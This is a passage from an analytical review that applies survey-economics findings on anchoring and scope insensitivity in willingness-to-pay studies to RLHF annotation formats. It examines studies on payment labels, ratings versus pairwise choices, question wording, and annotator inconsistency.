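In the referendum format, each person answers yes or no to one price, and the economist varies the price between people. The economist then uses the percentage of yes votes at each price to estimate the average amount people would pay. If 60% would pay $10, 30% would pay $20 and nobody would pay $30, the average is at least 60% of the first $10 plus 30% of the next $10, or $9. A few extra yes votes at high prices can raise this estimate a lot. If 17 more people in every 100 said yes at every price between $200 and $400, the average would rise by 0.17 × $200, or $34.

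In *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998) found that people do give such extra yes votes. They asked visitors to a San Francisco museum what they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills. They also asked another question about payment and three factual questions, including the height of the tallest redwood in California. As in Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiments, one group answered without an anchor and the others first compared their answer with one. The average answer for the seabirds was $20.30 after a $5 anchor and $143.12 after a $400 anchor. These averages give an anchoring index of 0.31. The index for the redwood is 0.55, since estimates rose from 282 to 844 feet as the anchor rose from 180 to 1,200 feet.

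The yes-or-no answers were also biased. Across the five questions, only 4.3% of people without an anchor gave an answer above the highest anchor, but 21.6% of those who saw this anchor said it was too low. The lowest anchor also biased answers upward, but by less. Without an anchor, 21.5% of answers fell below it, but only 15.8% of those who saw it said it was too high. As a result, the average payment implied by the yes-or-no answers was 4.13 times the average from open-ended questions, or 2.22 times with a method that makes fewer statistical assumptions.

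Anchoring explains such gaps better than the referendum format's incentives for honesty, which its defenders had credited. The corresponding ratios for the factual questions were 2.97 and 2.14, and respondents have no strategic reason to exaggerate the height of a redwood. According to *Referendum contingent valuation estimates*, the chance assignment of prices to questionnaires can also affect the results by itself. A form that asked "Would you pay $5 to get answer A instead of B?" would carry the same risks, even though annotators would only say yes or no.

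### Birds and other quantities

Even without an anchor, the amount people offer may barely depend on how much they would get for it. In a 1992 study, William Desvousges and colleagues told people that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds drowned in oil ponds each year, and asked what they would pay for nets to prevent it. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, so the implied price per bird fell from 4 cents to about a twentieth of a cent.

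Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, suggest that people picture one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers, and that their feelings about this image determine how much they offer to pay. They list similar results for other goods. British respondents offered only 29% more for a road safety program that would prevent three times as many injuries. Residents of four western US states offered only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one.

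The bird study has a flaw that may explain part of its result. Arrow and colleagues note that the questionnaire described 2,000 birds as much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 as about 2%, so people may have thought of both as almost nothing. People respond more to quantity when they see several quantities, because comparing them draws attention to the differences. But they tend to add an amount for the quantity instead of multiplying the price by it. In unpublished research that Kahneman and colleagues describe, people divided money between species that had declined by different percentages. A larger decline raised the contribution by about the same amount whether the species was popular or not. An annotator who priced errors this way might add $2 for "many mistakes", whether they were typos or wrong doses of ibuprofen.

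### Attitudes or preferences

Kahneman and colleagues think these results come not only from flawed technique but also from how people answer questions about public issues. In their view, people express an attitude, a feeling for or against something with a certain strength, on whatever scale the survey provides, rather than looking up an existing price. In one study, 1,441 museum visitors judged subsets of 37 public issues. Some said how much they would pay, and others rated the issues' importance, their support for action or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The issues ranked in much the same order by average payment as by rating, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.84.

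The dollar answers were much noisier than the ratings, however. Differences between issues accounted for 4% of the variation in payments and 8% to 16% of the variation in ratings. Taking logarithms raised the figure for payments to 8%, and using only each person's ranking of the issues raised it to 23%, close to the 26% to 28% for ranked ratings. So the information about the issues in the payments was mostly in their order, and the ratings provided it with less noise. Much of the noise in the payments came from people's different ideas of what counts as a large amount, as with the jurors who set punitive damages.

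Kahneman and colleagues also asked people about seven pairs of issues, each made up of an environmental problem and a public health problem. Among people who stated different payments for the two, only 41% offered more for the health problem. When others had to choose which program to keep, 66% of the choices favored health. This gap did not appear when both issues came from the same category. Kahneman and colleagues explain that someone pricing a threat to coral reefs thinks of other environmental problems, among which it looks serious, and remembers that she cares more about human health only when she compares the two directly. An annotator who prices one prompt at a time could likewise compare a flaw in a poem with other flaws in poems, and a flaw in medical advice with other flaws in medical advice. Her prices would then be least reliable for trade-offs between different kinds of prompts.

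Defenders of contingent valuation, among them Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell and Michael Hanemann, attribute many of these anomalies to poor surveys. A well-designed survey describes the program fully and asks people to vote on it, which is a familiar task, and Hanemann pointed out that such questions often predict real votes fairly well. In a 1994 survey about pollution off Los Angeles, Carson and colleagues found that people would pay more to restore four species than two. Kahneman and colleagues object that the two extra species were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, which people may value more than obscure fish. In an unpublished study that Carson and Mitchell described, payments rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23, when the risk from drinking water was about 600 times as large.

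By 2017, Johnston and colleagues considered it largely established that these surveys can detect effects of quantity. They also note that several of the supposed anomalies occur in real markets. But people may say they would pay more for a larger quantity without increasing the amount correctly. The economist Peter Diamond proposed a stricter standard, the add-up test. If someone would pay $30 to clean one lake and then another $20 to clean a second, she should be willing to pay $50 to clean both, apart from a small correction for having less money left. Kahneman and colleagues expect surveys to fail this test no matter how well they are designed. The stricter standard is the relevant one for training because a reward model treats an $8 improvement as worth exactly four $2 improvements.

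### Guidance for surveys since 1993

The dispute became urgent after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. Consultants for Exxon argued that surveys could not reliably measure the value of nature to people who would never visit it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for rules on damages from such spills, appointed a panel led by two Nobel laureates, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Arrow and colleagues concluded that a good survey could give a court a starting point for assessing damages, but not a final figure.

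Their standards were strict. They wanted personal interviews, a referendum question with the option not to answer, and reminders of what else people could buy with the money. Researchers should ask what people would pay, since questions about compensation invite higher answers, and choose the more cautious design whenever they are in doubt. The panel would regard a survey as unreliable if its answers responded too little to the size of the damage. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996) later examined its verdict in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?*

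Johnston and colleagues replaced these guidelines with broader ones after a review of the literature and several years of consultation. They kept the referendum but dropped the demand for personal interviews, which had never been widely adopted and predated internet surveys. They also covered choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes, usually including cost. And they put more weight on whether respondents believe their answers could affect both a decision and what they will have to pay. Their article remains a standard reference. A guide from MARBEFES (2026), a European project on marine biodiversity, cites it on survey design.

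None of this guidance eliminates the pull of the offered price, which Green and colleagues found in the referendum format that both sets of guidelines favor. But Arrow and colleagues also proposed a way around the problem, after learning from market researchers that surveys predict relative demand better than absolute demand. Experts could set damages for a few standard oil spills, and later surveys would ask whether people would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent Standard Spill A. Kahneman and colleagues reject the theory behind contingent valuation, that people have prices in their heads, but they recommend almost the same method. People would compare a new problem with benchmark scenarios, preferably by rating importance instead of naming sums, and experts and politicians would set dollar values for the benchmarks.

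### Why choices cannot settle trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned to payments because ordinary comparisons record which answer is better but not how much the difference matters. Suppose two models give different answers to only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the ibuprofen question, and Model 2 writes the better birthday poem. A developer of medical software prefers Model 1 because it cares mostly about the first prompt, while a greeting card company cares mostly about the second and prefers Model 2. Both agree on which answer to each prompt is better, so their comparisons are identical. Any algorithm that uses only these comparisons has to give both the same model, even though they prefer different ones.

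This proves their theorem that no algorithm trained only on which of two answers to the same prompt is better can find the most preferred model for every set of feasible models and every preference between models. More comparisons of this kind don't help, since the two developers would agree on all of them.

The theorem matters only if training has to make trade-offs. If the developer could have a model with both the better medical answer and the better poem, comparisons would be enough to identify it. To show that trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out prompts during training with DPO, which fits a language model directly to comparisons. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss. Training made some answers worse, although a better algorithm or a larger model might have prevented some of this.

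The theorem covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so it also doesn't show that annotators have to name amounts. The question "Which matters more, the better ibuprofen answer or the better poem?" requires only a choice, not an amount, and it would distinguish the two developers immediately. The theorem implies that information linking prompts is needed, and money is one way to get it.

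### Training on payments

For each pair of answers, an annotator states the most she would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Call this amount w. If A is the better answer, the loss for the reward model is

(r(A) − r(B) − w)²

If w is 8 and the reward model puts A ahead by 5, the loss is 9. The loss falls to zero when the gap reaches 8 and rises again as the gap widens further, but the Bradley-Terry loss for a single comparison keeps falling as the gap widens. Whitfill and Slocum mostly used cardinal DPO (CDPO), a version without a separate reward model that replaces r with DPO's implied reward.

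Squared-error training provably leads to the best feasible model if the data include accurate payments for every possible pair. The proof assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much she has already spent. It also assumes that the stated payments equal the real differences in value, which critics of contingent valuation dispute.

Five annotators judged over 25,000 pairs of answers for the CardinalPrefs dataset, drawn from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. The annotators were undergraduates and freelancers who earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreement. They reported that naming an amount took only 6% to 10% longer than just choosing an answer. One annotator valued a proper answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" at 0.13. These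 amounts are plausible, but a 1-7 scale would probably have separated the two cases as well. On a small separate set of pairs, agreement between annotators was about 67%.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley-Terry model, since their distribution is more peaked than the logistic curve the model assumes. This argument is weak because the model assumes a logistic distribution for the errors in judging a single pair, not for the differences in value across thousands of pairs, which depend on the pairs a developer collects. Testing the assumption would require many judgments of each pair, but each pair in the training data had only one annotator.

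### Three experiments with payment labels

In the first experiment, which resembled the proof, two candidate models differed on three prompts. Annotators chose between the answers to each prompt, said how much they would pay for the answer they chose, and then said which model they preferred overall. Suppose someone would pay $10 for Model 1's answer to one prompt and $1 each for Model 2's answers to the other two. Model 2 wins two of the three comparisons, but Model 1 is ahead by $8. Whitfill and Slocum gave the choices to DPO and the payments to CDPO, and checked which model each method favored.

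CDPO favored the annotator's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Only CDPO was right in 32 of these, only DPO was right in 4, and both counted as right in the other 12 because the annotator had no preference. This is the study's best evidence that the payments contain useful information, because the annotators' overall choices didn't involve numbers.

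Even so, the advantage may be smaller than it looks. The annotators had just written down three amounts when they chose a model, and some may have added them up to stay consistent. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several designs and expanded this one because its results looked promising, which tends to favor designs that did well by chance. Their standard errors match a calculation that treats all 401 cases as independent, though the cases came from a small group of people. And because each person's amounts were used to predict only that person's choice, the experiment could not test whether different people's dollar amounts were comparable.

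In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the annotators. DPO learned which answer in each pair had the higher reward, and CDPO learned the exact difference in reward. The CDPO model's average reward was about 50% higher, and it was better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model was after 14,000. This shows the value of perfect measurements of preference strength, but not the value of human payments, because the labels had no human noise and the same reward model produced the labels and scored the results.

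The third experiment used the real payments to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Arena-Hard, in the last row, is a test that counts wins against GPT-4:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with annotators' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement on differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
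| Agreement on differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The second row favors CDPO by design, since a model trained on payments should do better on a measure that weights pairs by payment. CDPO had the same advantage in predicting held-out payments, where its error was 56% smaller than DPO's. The third row is fairer, because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the importance of each difference without using the payments. The gains on substance and losses on style are also what one would hope for if annotators pay more for substance.

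But agreement of about 51% is barely better than guessing, so neither method learned much about which answers the annotators would choose. The results also depend heavily on β, the penalty for drifting from the original model. The table uses β = 0.1. With β = 0.01, agreement was 50% for DPO and 65% for CDPO, and with β = 0.25 it was 34% for both, well below chance. The Arena-Hard result is the most independent of the annotators, but it compares two low scores, and Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for it.

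### Payment labels in light of the survey evidence

The annotators didn't have to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of earlier experiments to argue that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly, whereas Arrow and colleagues were persuaded that hypothetical payments tend to be too high. This disagreement matters less here than in court, because if annotators doubled every amount, all the reward gaps would double, and the developer could correct this with β. Exaggeration would matter if it were greater for some improvements than for others, for example because annotators thought a good person should pay a lot for safety.

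The annotators also had little personal stake in the answers. Someone with a healthy stomach who prices an answer about ibuprofen is valuing a benefit to a stranger, which is more like answering a survey about seabirds than shopping. Her $12 may express how bad the other answer seemed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues warn in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that annotators may not have settled preferences on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If some people's yes-or-no verdicts are this unstable, asking them to state the strength of a preference in dollars is unlikely to help.

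The annotators typed their amounts into empty boxes, so no starting bid or offered price could influence them. But both sets of survey guidelines criticize this open-ended format, and the first amounts an annotator wrote may have set the level of the rest. Whitfill and Slocum didn't vary any anchor, so their data can't show how much this mattered. For part of the data, they changed the unit by declaring one reference improvement to be worth 1 and asking for other values relative to it. Comparing these ratios with the dollar amounts could have shown something about the effect of the unit, but they pooled the two to get a larger dataset and report no comparison.

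Their treatment of the unit is harder to defend. They recommend money partly because a dollar means the same to everyone, but they also propose dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes the dollar as a common unit. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by one constant leaves preferences between models unchanged, but the theorem does not cover using a different constant for each annotator. Suppose one annotator judges medical prompts and offers $2, $4 and $12, while another judges poems and offers $0.50, $1 and $3. After the division, their numbers are identical. This is the right correction if the first annotator merely likes large numbers, but if medical improvements really are worth four times as much, it removes the information about trade-offs that the payments were supposed to supply. With no overlap between annotators in the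 training data, it is impossible to tell from the amounts alone which is true.

The experiments on coherent arbitrariness offer some support for the division, since anchors changed the level of a person's prices much more than the ratios between them. But a developer who accepts this argument is using money as a personal scale with no upper limit, and that scale doesn't have to be in dollars. Ratings from 0 to 100 might work equally well, and the museum visitors' ratings were less noisy than their payments. Whitfill and Slocum compared payments only with choices, so their results can't show whether the gains come from using money or would come from any measure of preference strength. *ResponseRank* uses response times, without asking for an amount, and recovers differences in value better than the Bradley-Terry model does.

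The study also lacks a test of scope, which would be easy to add. An annotator could price the step from a poor answer to a decent one, the step from the decent answer to an excellent one, and the full step from poor to excellent. The squared-error loss assumes that the first two amounts add up to the third. If annotators offered $5 for each, as the bird study suggests they might, no set of rewards could fit all three exactly.

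The benchmarks that economists and psychologists proposed for oil spills would also suit annotation. A developer could choose a few reference improvements, such as correcting a typo, adding a missing warning and correcting a dangerous dose, and ask annotators which one is closest in importance to a new improvement. That would make judgments comparable across prompts without asking anyone for a price, but the developer would have to decide how much more important it is to correct a dangerous dose than a typo.

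## Annotation experiments: the same outputs judged in different formats

Judging keyboards, noises and seabirds is very different from judging a chatbot's answers. The direct way to measure how much format matters for training data is to have people judge the same model outputs in two formats. Few researchers have done this, and their results are easy to misread. People disagree with each other, and with their own earlier answers, even when the format stays the same, so only disagreement beyond that level is evidence that the format affected their judgments.

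### Early tests on translation and dialogue

Before RLHF became common, researchers evaluating translation and dialogue systems had to choose a format for human judgments. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected five-point ratings and pairwise comparisons of machine translations. The two formats were about equally reliable, both between annotators and when one annotator judged the same item twice. Ratings were the most reliable once each annotator's scores were standardized, and a reward model also learned more easily from ratings than from comparisons.

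*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) applied magnitude estimation to computer-generated text. Annotators saw the outputs of several systems together and gave each a number relative to a reference item. Their judgments were more consistent than those from ordinary rating scales. But the method changes both the scale and the display, so the reference item may not explain the improvement.

Higher consistency may not mean better judgments. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowd workers evaluate the output of dialogue systems and concluded that anchoring may cause an increase in consistency. Agreement was also a misleading sign of quality in the noise auction.

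### Ratings and choices for 500 pairs

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran the first large test of this kind on a general-purpose language model. They took 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model that could follow instructions. One group of crowd workers scored each of the 1,000 answers by itself from 1 to 7. Another group saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. Four people judged every item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them. They then turned the ratings into choices, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4. This is how often each combination occurred:

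| | Choosers: equal | Choosers: A | Choosers: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Raters: A | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Raters: B | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The raters and the choosers reached the same verdict on 40.6% of the pairs. On 45%, one group saw a tie and the other picked a winner, and on only 14% did the groups pick opposite winners. Bansal and colleagues concluded that about 60% of the data could yield contradictory preferences depending on the format, a figure that includes the pairs where only one group saw a tie. Where both groups picked a winner, they picked the same one 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

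The number of ties depended heavily on the forms. The comparison form labeled its tie option "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". The rating form didn't discourage raters from giving two answers the same score, and they couldn't have deliberately avoided doing so because they saw one answer at a time. Rounding may have created more ties. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people, they averaged three ratings and rounded the result to a whole number. If they did the same here, ratings of 5, 5 and 6 for one answer and 4, 5 and 5 for the other both became 5, which hid a small difference. The raters also gave many answers a 7, so they couldn't show that one of two such answers was better.

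### Chance and ordinary disagreement

Some agreement would occur even if the two formats measured completely unrelated things. The raters' scores implied a tie for 40.8% of the pairs, a win for A in 29.1% and a win for B in 30.0%. The choosers' figures were 30.9%, 32.0% and 37.1%. If the verdicts were independent, the groups would agree on

0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 ≈ 0.33

or 33% of the pairs. The observed 40.6% is not much better.

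But people who used the same format did not agree well either. Bansal and colleagues compared the majority choice of three people with the choice of a fourth and found 62.7% agreement, using a more generous rule that gives half a point when one side says "equal" and the other picks a winner. By the same rule, the ratings and the choices agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45%), while chance would give about 56%. On this measure, switching formats reduced agreement no more than switching from the group of three to a fourth person.

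This comparison slightly understates the effect of the format. Three people's combined verdict is steadier than one person's, so if ratings and choices measured exactly the same thing, two groups of three should have agreed somewhat more often than a group of three and a single person. The format probably has some effect, but the study can't show how large it is. Measuring it would require two separate groups of raters, to see how often ratings agree with ratings, and two separate groups of choosers. The researchers repeated the analysis with different sets of three annotators out of the four, and the rate of disagreement hardly changed (a standard deviation of 1.6 points). But these repeats don't isolate the effect of the format, because any two such sets share at least two people and each repeat still compared ratings with choices.

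The study also used different annotators for each format. Thirteen gave all the ratings, and another thirteen made all the choices. If the raters happened to care more about following instructions and the choosers more about style, that difference would look like an effect of the format.

A smaller test in the appendix suggests that the difference between scores and choices is not the main cause. Annotators saw both answers side by side and gave each a score from 1 to 7. These scores implied a different verdict from the separate scores on 58% of 500 pairs, about the same rate as before, even though both sets of scores used the same scale. The cause could be the side-by-side display, as in Hsee's experiments with dishes, or ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues do not report how often the side-by-side scores matched the choices, which would have tested whether scores and choices agree once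 people see both options, as they did in the experiments with gambles.

Ratings and choices disagreed more often when the two answers had similar ratings. The higher-rated answer led by an average of 1.58 points when the two formats picked the same winner and 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners. Noise would produce this pattern, because a small lead is easy to reverse, but so would a format that changes how annotators weigh accuracy against style when two answers are nearly equal.

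For 50 prompts, annotators also explained their verdicts. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that obeyed a long list of rules, and both answers broke some of them. The raters gave A scores of 4, 4 and 5, and B scores of 2, 1 and 2, mostly listing the rules that B broke. Yet two of the three choosers preferred B, one of them because A was "kind of boring in comparison". A rater has little besides the instructions to judge an answer against, while a chooser can also compare it with the other answer. It would be a mistake to generalize from this example, though, because the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which raters reward dense answers and choosers care more about accuracy. Preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, so length can't explain the choices.

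### Testing a model in the format of its training data

The format of an evaluation can also affect which training method appears to work. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, and used each for best-of-n with n set to 64. Human labels would have cost too much at this scale, so the labels came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. People then compared the selected answers to 553 new prompts with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When they judged by choosing, Alpaca's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, with ties counted as half a win. The reward models raised the win rate by these amounts:

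| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Each evaluation method favored the reward model trained on the same kind of data. But the advantage was only 0.7 points when people rated outputs, and with 553 prompts, chance alone can easily move the gap between two win rates by three points. Training on choices therefore looked better when people chose between outputs, while the two kinds of training looked equally good when people rated them.

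The reversal is clearer when GPT-3.5 does the judging. In one such test, with a smaller reward model, answers selected by the ratings model won 47.7% of the time when judged by ratings and 43.9% when judged by choices. Answers selected by the choices model won 42.0% by ratings and 47.3% by choices. This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels. Each reward model had learned GPT-3.5's tendencies in one format, and GPT-3.5 then judged answers selected using those tendencies. The human evaluation doesn't have this problem.

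The ratings model used squared error and the choices model used the Bradley-Terry loss, so the loss, rather than the data, could have caused the difference. To test this, Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into choices and trained both models with the same loss, and the reversal remained. The reversal shrank to about one point in each direction when they trained Alpaca to imitate the selected answers instead of selecting among 64 answers at the time of use.

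A developer who both trains and evaluates with choices might report a gain of 11 points where ratings would have shown four. It is not obvious which number is right, since joint and separate evaluation each have advantages, but evaluating in both formats shows whether an improvement depends on the format. The exact numbers are dated, since Alpaca made mistakes that current models rarely make. Current models' answers often differ more subtly, and contradictions were more common on close pairs, so the format might matter more today than in 2023.

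### Changing only the question

An experiment can isolate the effect of wording by holding the format constant. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) always used pairwise comparisons, and changed the question, the annotators' training or the information on the page. Participants compared short paths through a simple video game rather than pieces of text. In the game, a delivery vehicle loses a point for most moves, gains one for each coin, earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Every participant learned these values first, so the researchers knew what the participants were supposed to value, which developers never know about real annotators.

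There are two reasonable ways to apply these values to a path that stops before the game ends. One is to count the points earned along the path, which the researchers call partial return. The other is to measure how far the path falls short of the best possible play, which they call regret. Suppose path A spends three moves collecting coins, for a net score of 0, and path B drives three squares toward the destination, for a score of −3. Partial return favors A, but regret favors B if finishing the trip from where A stops would lose over three more points than finishing from where B stops. Annotators face a similar decision when they compare single replies from the middle of a conversation. For the man with the stomach ache, one reply might contain immediate advice and another the question that leads to better advice later.

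The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?". The table shows what happened when the researchers replaced it. In some tests, they added tunnels with random exits, so that a good decision could have a bad result:

| Game | Question | Intended basis for the choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tunnels | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points along the path | Small shift, as intended |
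| No tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| Tunnels | "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |
| Tunnels | "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | Points so far plus prospects, including luck | No significant shift as intended, but a shift toward regret |

The question about decision-making may have had little effect because people already judged that way. With the neutral question, their choices fitted regret better than partial return. The last row is more troubling for anyone who writes annotation forms, because the researchers carefully worded the question to target a specific kind of judgment, and people shifted toward a different one.

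Each version of the question had only nine or ten participants. The statistical tests treated each choice as independent, although one person's choices are likely to be similar, so the significant results are less secure than they appear. In the game without tunnels, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for failing a test of the rules or preferring a path that ended in a crash. The results describe people who understood the task well, and wording might influence others more.

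Training had a stronger effect than wording. Ten people learned to calculate partial return and ten learned to calculate regret, with practice and feedback, and both groups' choices moved clearly toward the method they had learned. Exclusions complicate this comparison too. The researchers excluded nine of 19 people in the untrained group and nine of 19 in the partial-return group, but only one of 11 in the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. When other participants learned a method in the delivery game and then judged paths in a new game about a spaceship, only the partial-return training carried over. Those who had learned regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect the calculation tired them.

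Displaying a number also changed people's choices. About 40 people saw each path's partial return next to it, and about 40 others saw its regret. No one told them to use the numbers, but each group's choices moved toward the measure it saw. Unlike a random case number, these numbers measured what participants were judging. Annotators who see each answer's length or reading level might similarly conclude that this is what counts.

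Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this influence as a tool. Developers usually look for a formula that fits how people choose, but they could also teach people to choose in the way the formula assumes. In the game without tunnels, an algorithm more often learned nearly perfect play from answers to either reworded question, provided that it assumed the matching basis for choices. But training people to use partial return made the learned rewards worse, even though their choices fitted the formula better. Outside a game, no one knows the true values, so a developer could not easily tell whether training had helped annotators express their values or had replaced them.

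### One annotator, two scores

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether annotators' own ratings are stable by looking for accidental repeats in PRISM, the dataset of conversations that Raj used to study how people convert reward into scores. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated replies to two nearly identical prompts. In 136 of these (19.9%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

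This figure does not show how often people contradicted themselves, because many of the replies they rated were different. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 cases, but the replies were identical in only 65, and the same model wrote both replies in only 44. A person who gives 90 to a good reply and 60 to a mediocre one has not contradicted herself. Calculating the rate of self-contradiction would also require knowing how many of the other 547 cases had identical replies, which Ghafouri and colleagues do not report.

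The 15-point threshold is also low. They chose it because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's scores, but if those shifts were normally distributed around zero, noise alone would push about 32% of them past it. Their average gap of 23.7 points is hard to reconcile with the 19.9%. If four-fifths of the gaps were under 15 points, the rest would have to average at least 58 points, but the 44 they examined closely averaged 35.

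Those 44 cases are still interesting, because the same person gave very different scores to the same text. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Example | What to do with it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no opinion but has to give a score | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 57% |
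| Constructed preference: she forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask a better question | 32% |
| Measurement artifact: she misreads the reply or misuses the scale | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the form or screen annotators | 9% |
| Genuine preference: she has a real opinion, perhaps not yet a settled one | A reply that agreed with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Use it for training | 2% |

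The categories are useful because each calls for a different remedy, and a formula that treats every error as noise can't tell them apart. But the sorting relied on the researchers' opinion of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content. They classified all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from how they defined the category.

The comparison set could also explain why scores for the greeting varied. At the start of each PRISM conversation, people saw replies from several models side by side. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" could deserve a 100 next to two garbled replies and a 10 next to two warmer ones. Parducci's range-frequency theory predicts such swings even when people's opinions are stable. In that case, a developer who excluded the scores as non-attitudes would lose good information, and should instead compare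 each score with the others from the same screen.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were from 0 to 100. They picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. On these pairs, 16.7% of the differences between a person's two ratings were larger than 30 points. The averages are more informative:

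| Topic of the prompts | Average for one wording | Average for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 |

For the app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the changes went in both directions and the average stayed almost the same. That looks like the error e in score = v + b + e, which averages out. For the reactor, the average moved by 15 points, which could be a shared shift b caused by the wording or a real difference in value. The higher-rated prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks how to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. An annotator could reasonably find one request more reckless than the other, in which case the prompts were not equivalent.

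People whose ratings were less consistent also rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency pushes the data toward leniency, but the scale's upper limit may explain the gap instead. Someone who rates nearly every dangerous prompt between 90 and 100 can't differ from herself by 15 points, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would then remove lenient people along with careless ones, which could explain some of the majority verdicts that changed after the researchers applied this filter. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

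For new datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of two answers, and asking about related items. They acknowledge that these checks miss annotators who consistently interpret a word such as "helpful" in different ways. Repeating an item also misses distortion from a constant anchor, such as a reference answer that always appears on the page, because an annotator can give the same distorted score each time. Only deliberately changing the suspected anchor would reveal the distortion.

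### Annotation as a survey

Survey researchers routinely make such deliberate changes, giving different versions of a question to random parts of a sample, as Schwarz and colleagues did with the numbers on their scales. Several papers from 2026 argue that developers should treat annotation in the same way. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) describe RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation. They read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onward, and concluded that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge whether a deployed model reflects a range of views. Even small details can matter, because someone who saw the choices from the Alpaca experiment but not the words "Use Sparingly" on the form might think that people rarely found two answers equally good.

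Whether an effect of wording counts as a distortion depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three such roles: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, so the designers should choose people likely to judge as they would. Training annotators to follow a rule, as in the delivery game, is appropriate under this model. In the evidence model, annotators' judgments are evidence about a question, so designers should choose people with relevant knowledge or good judgment and avoid teaching them what to conclude, which would spoil the evidence.

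*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* discusses whether to tell annotators how developers will use their answers, since knowing this can change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgment to instill norms they wanted it to learn. An annotator who prefers a reassuring answer about ibuprofen for herself might pick the more cautious one if she knows her choice will train a system used by millions. Developers should therefore ask what she prefers if they want to know what users like, and tell her what the choice is for if they want to know how a medical assistant ought to behave.

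## Model judges: format, scale and choice of baseline model

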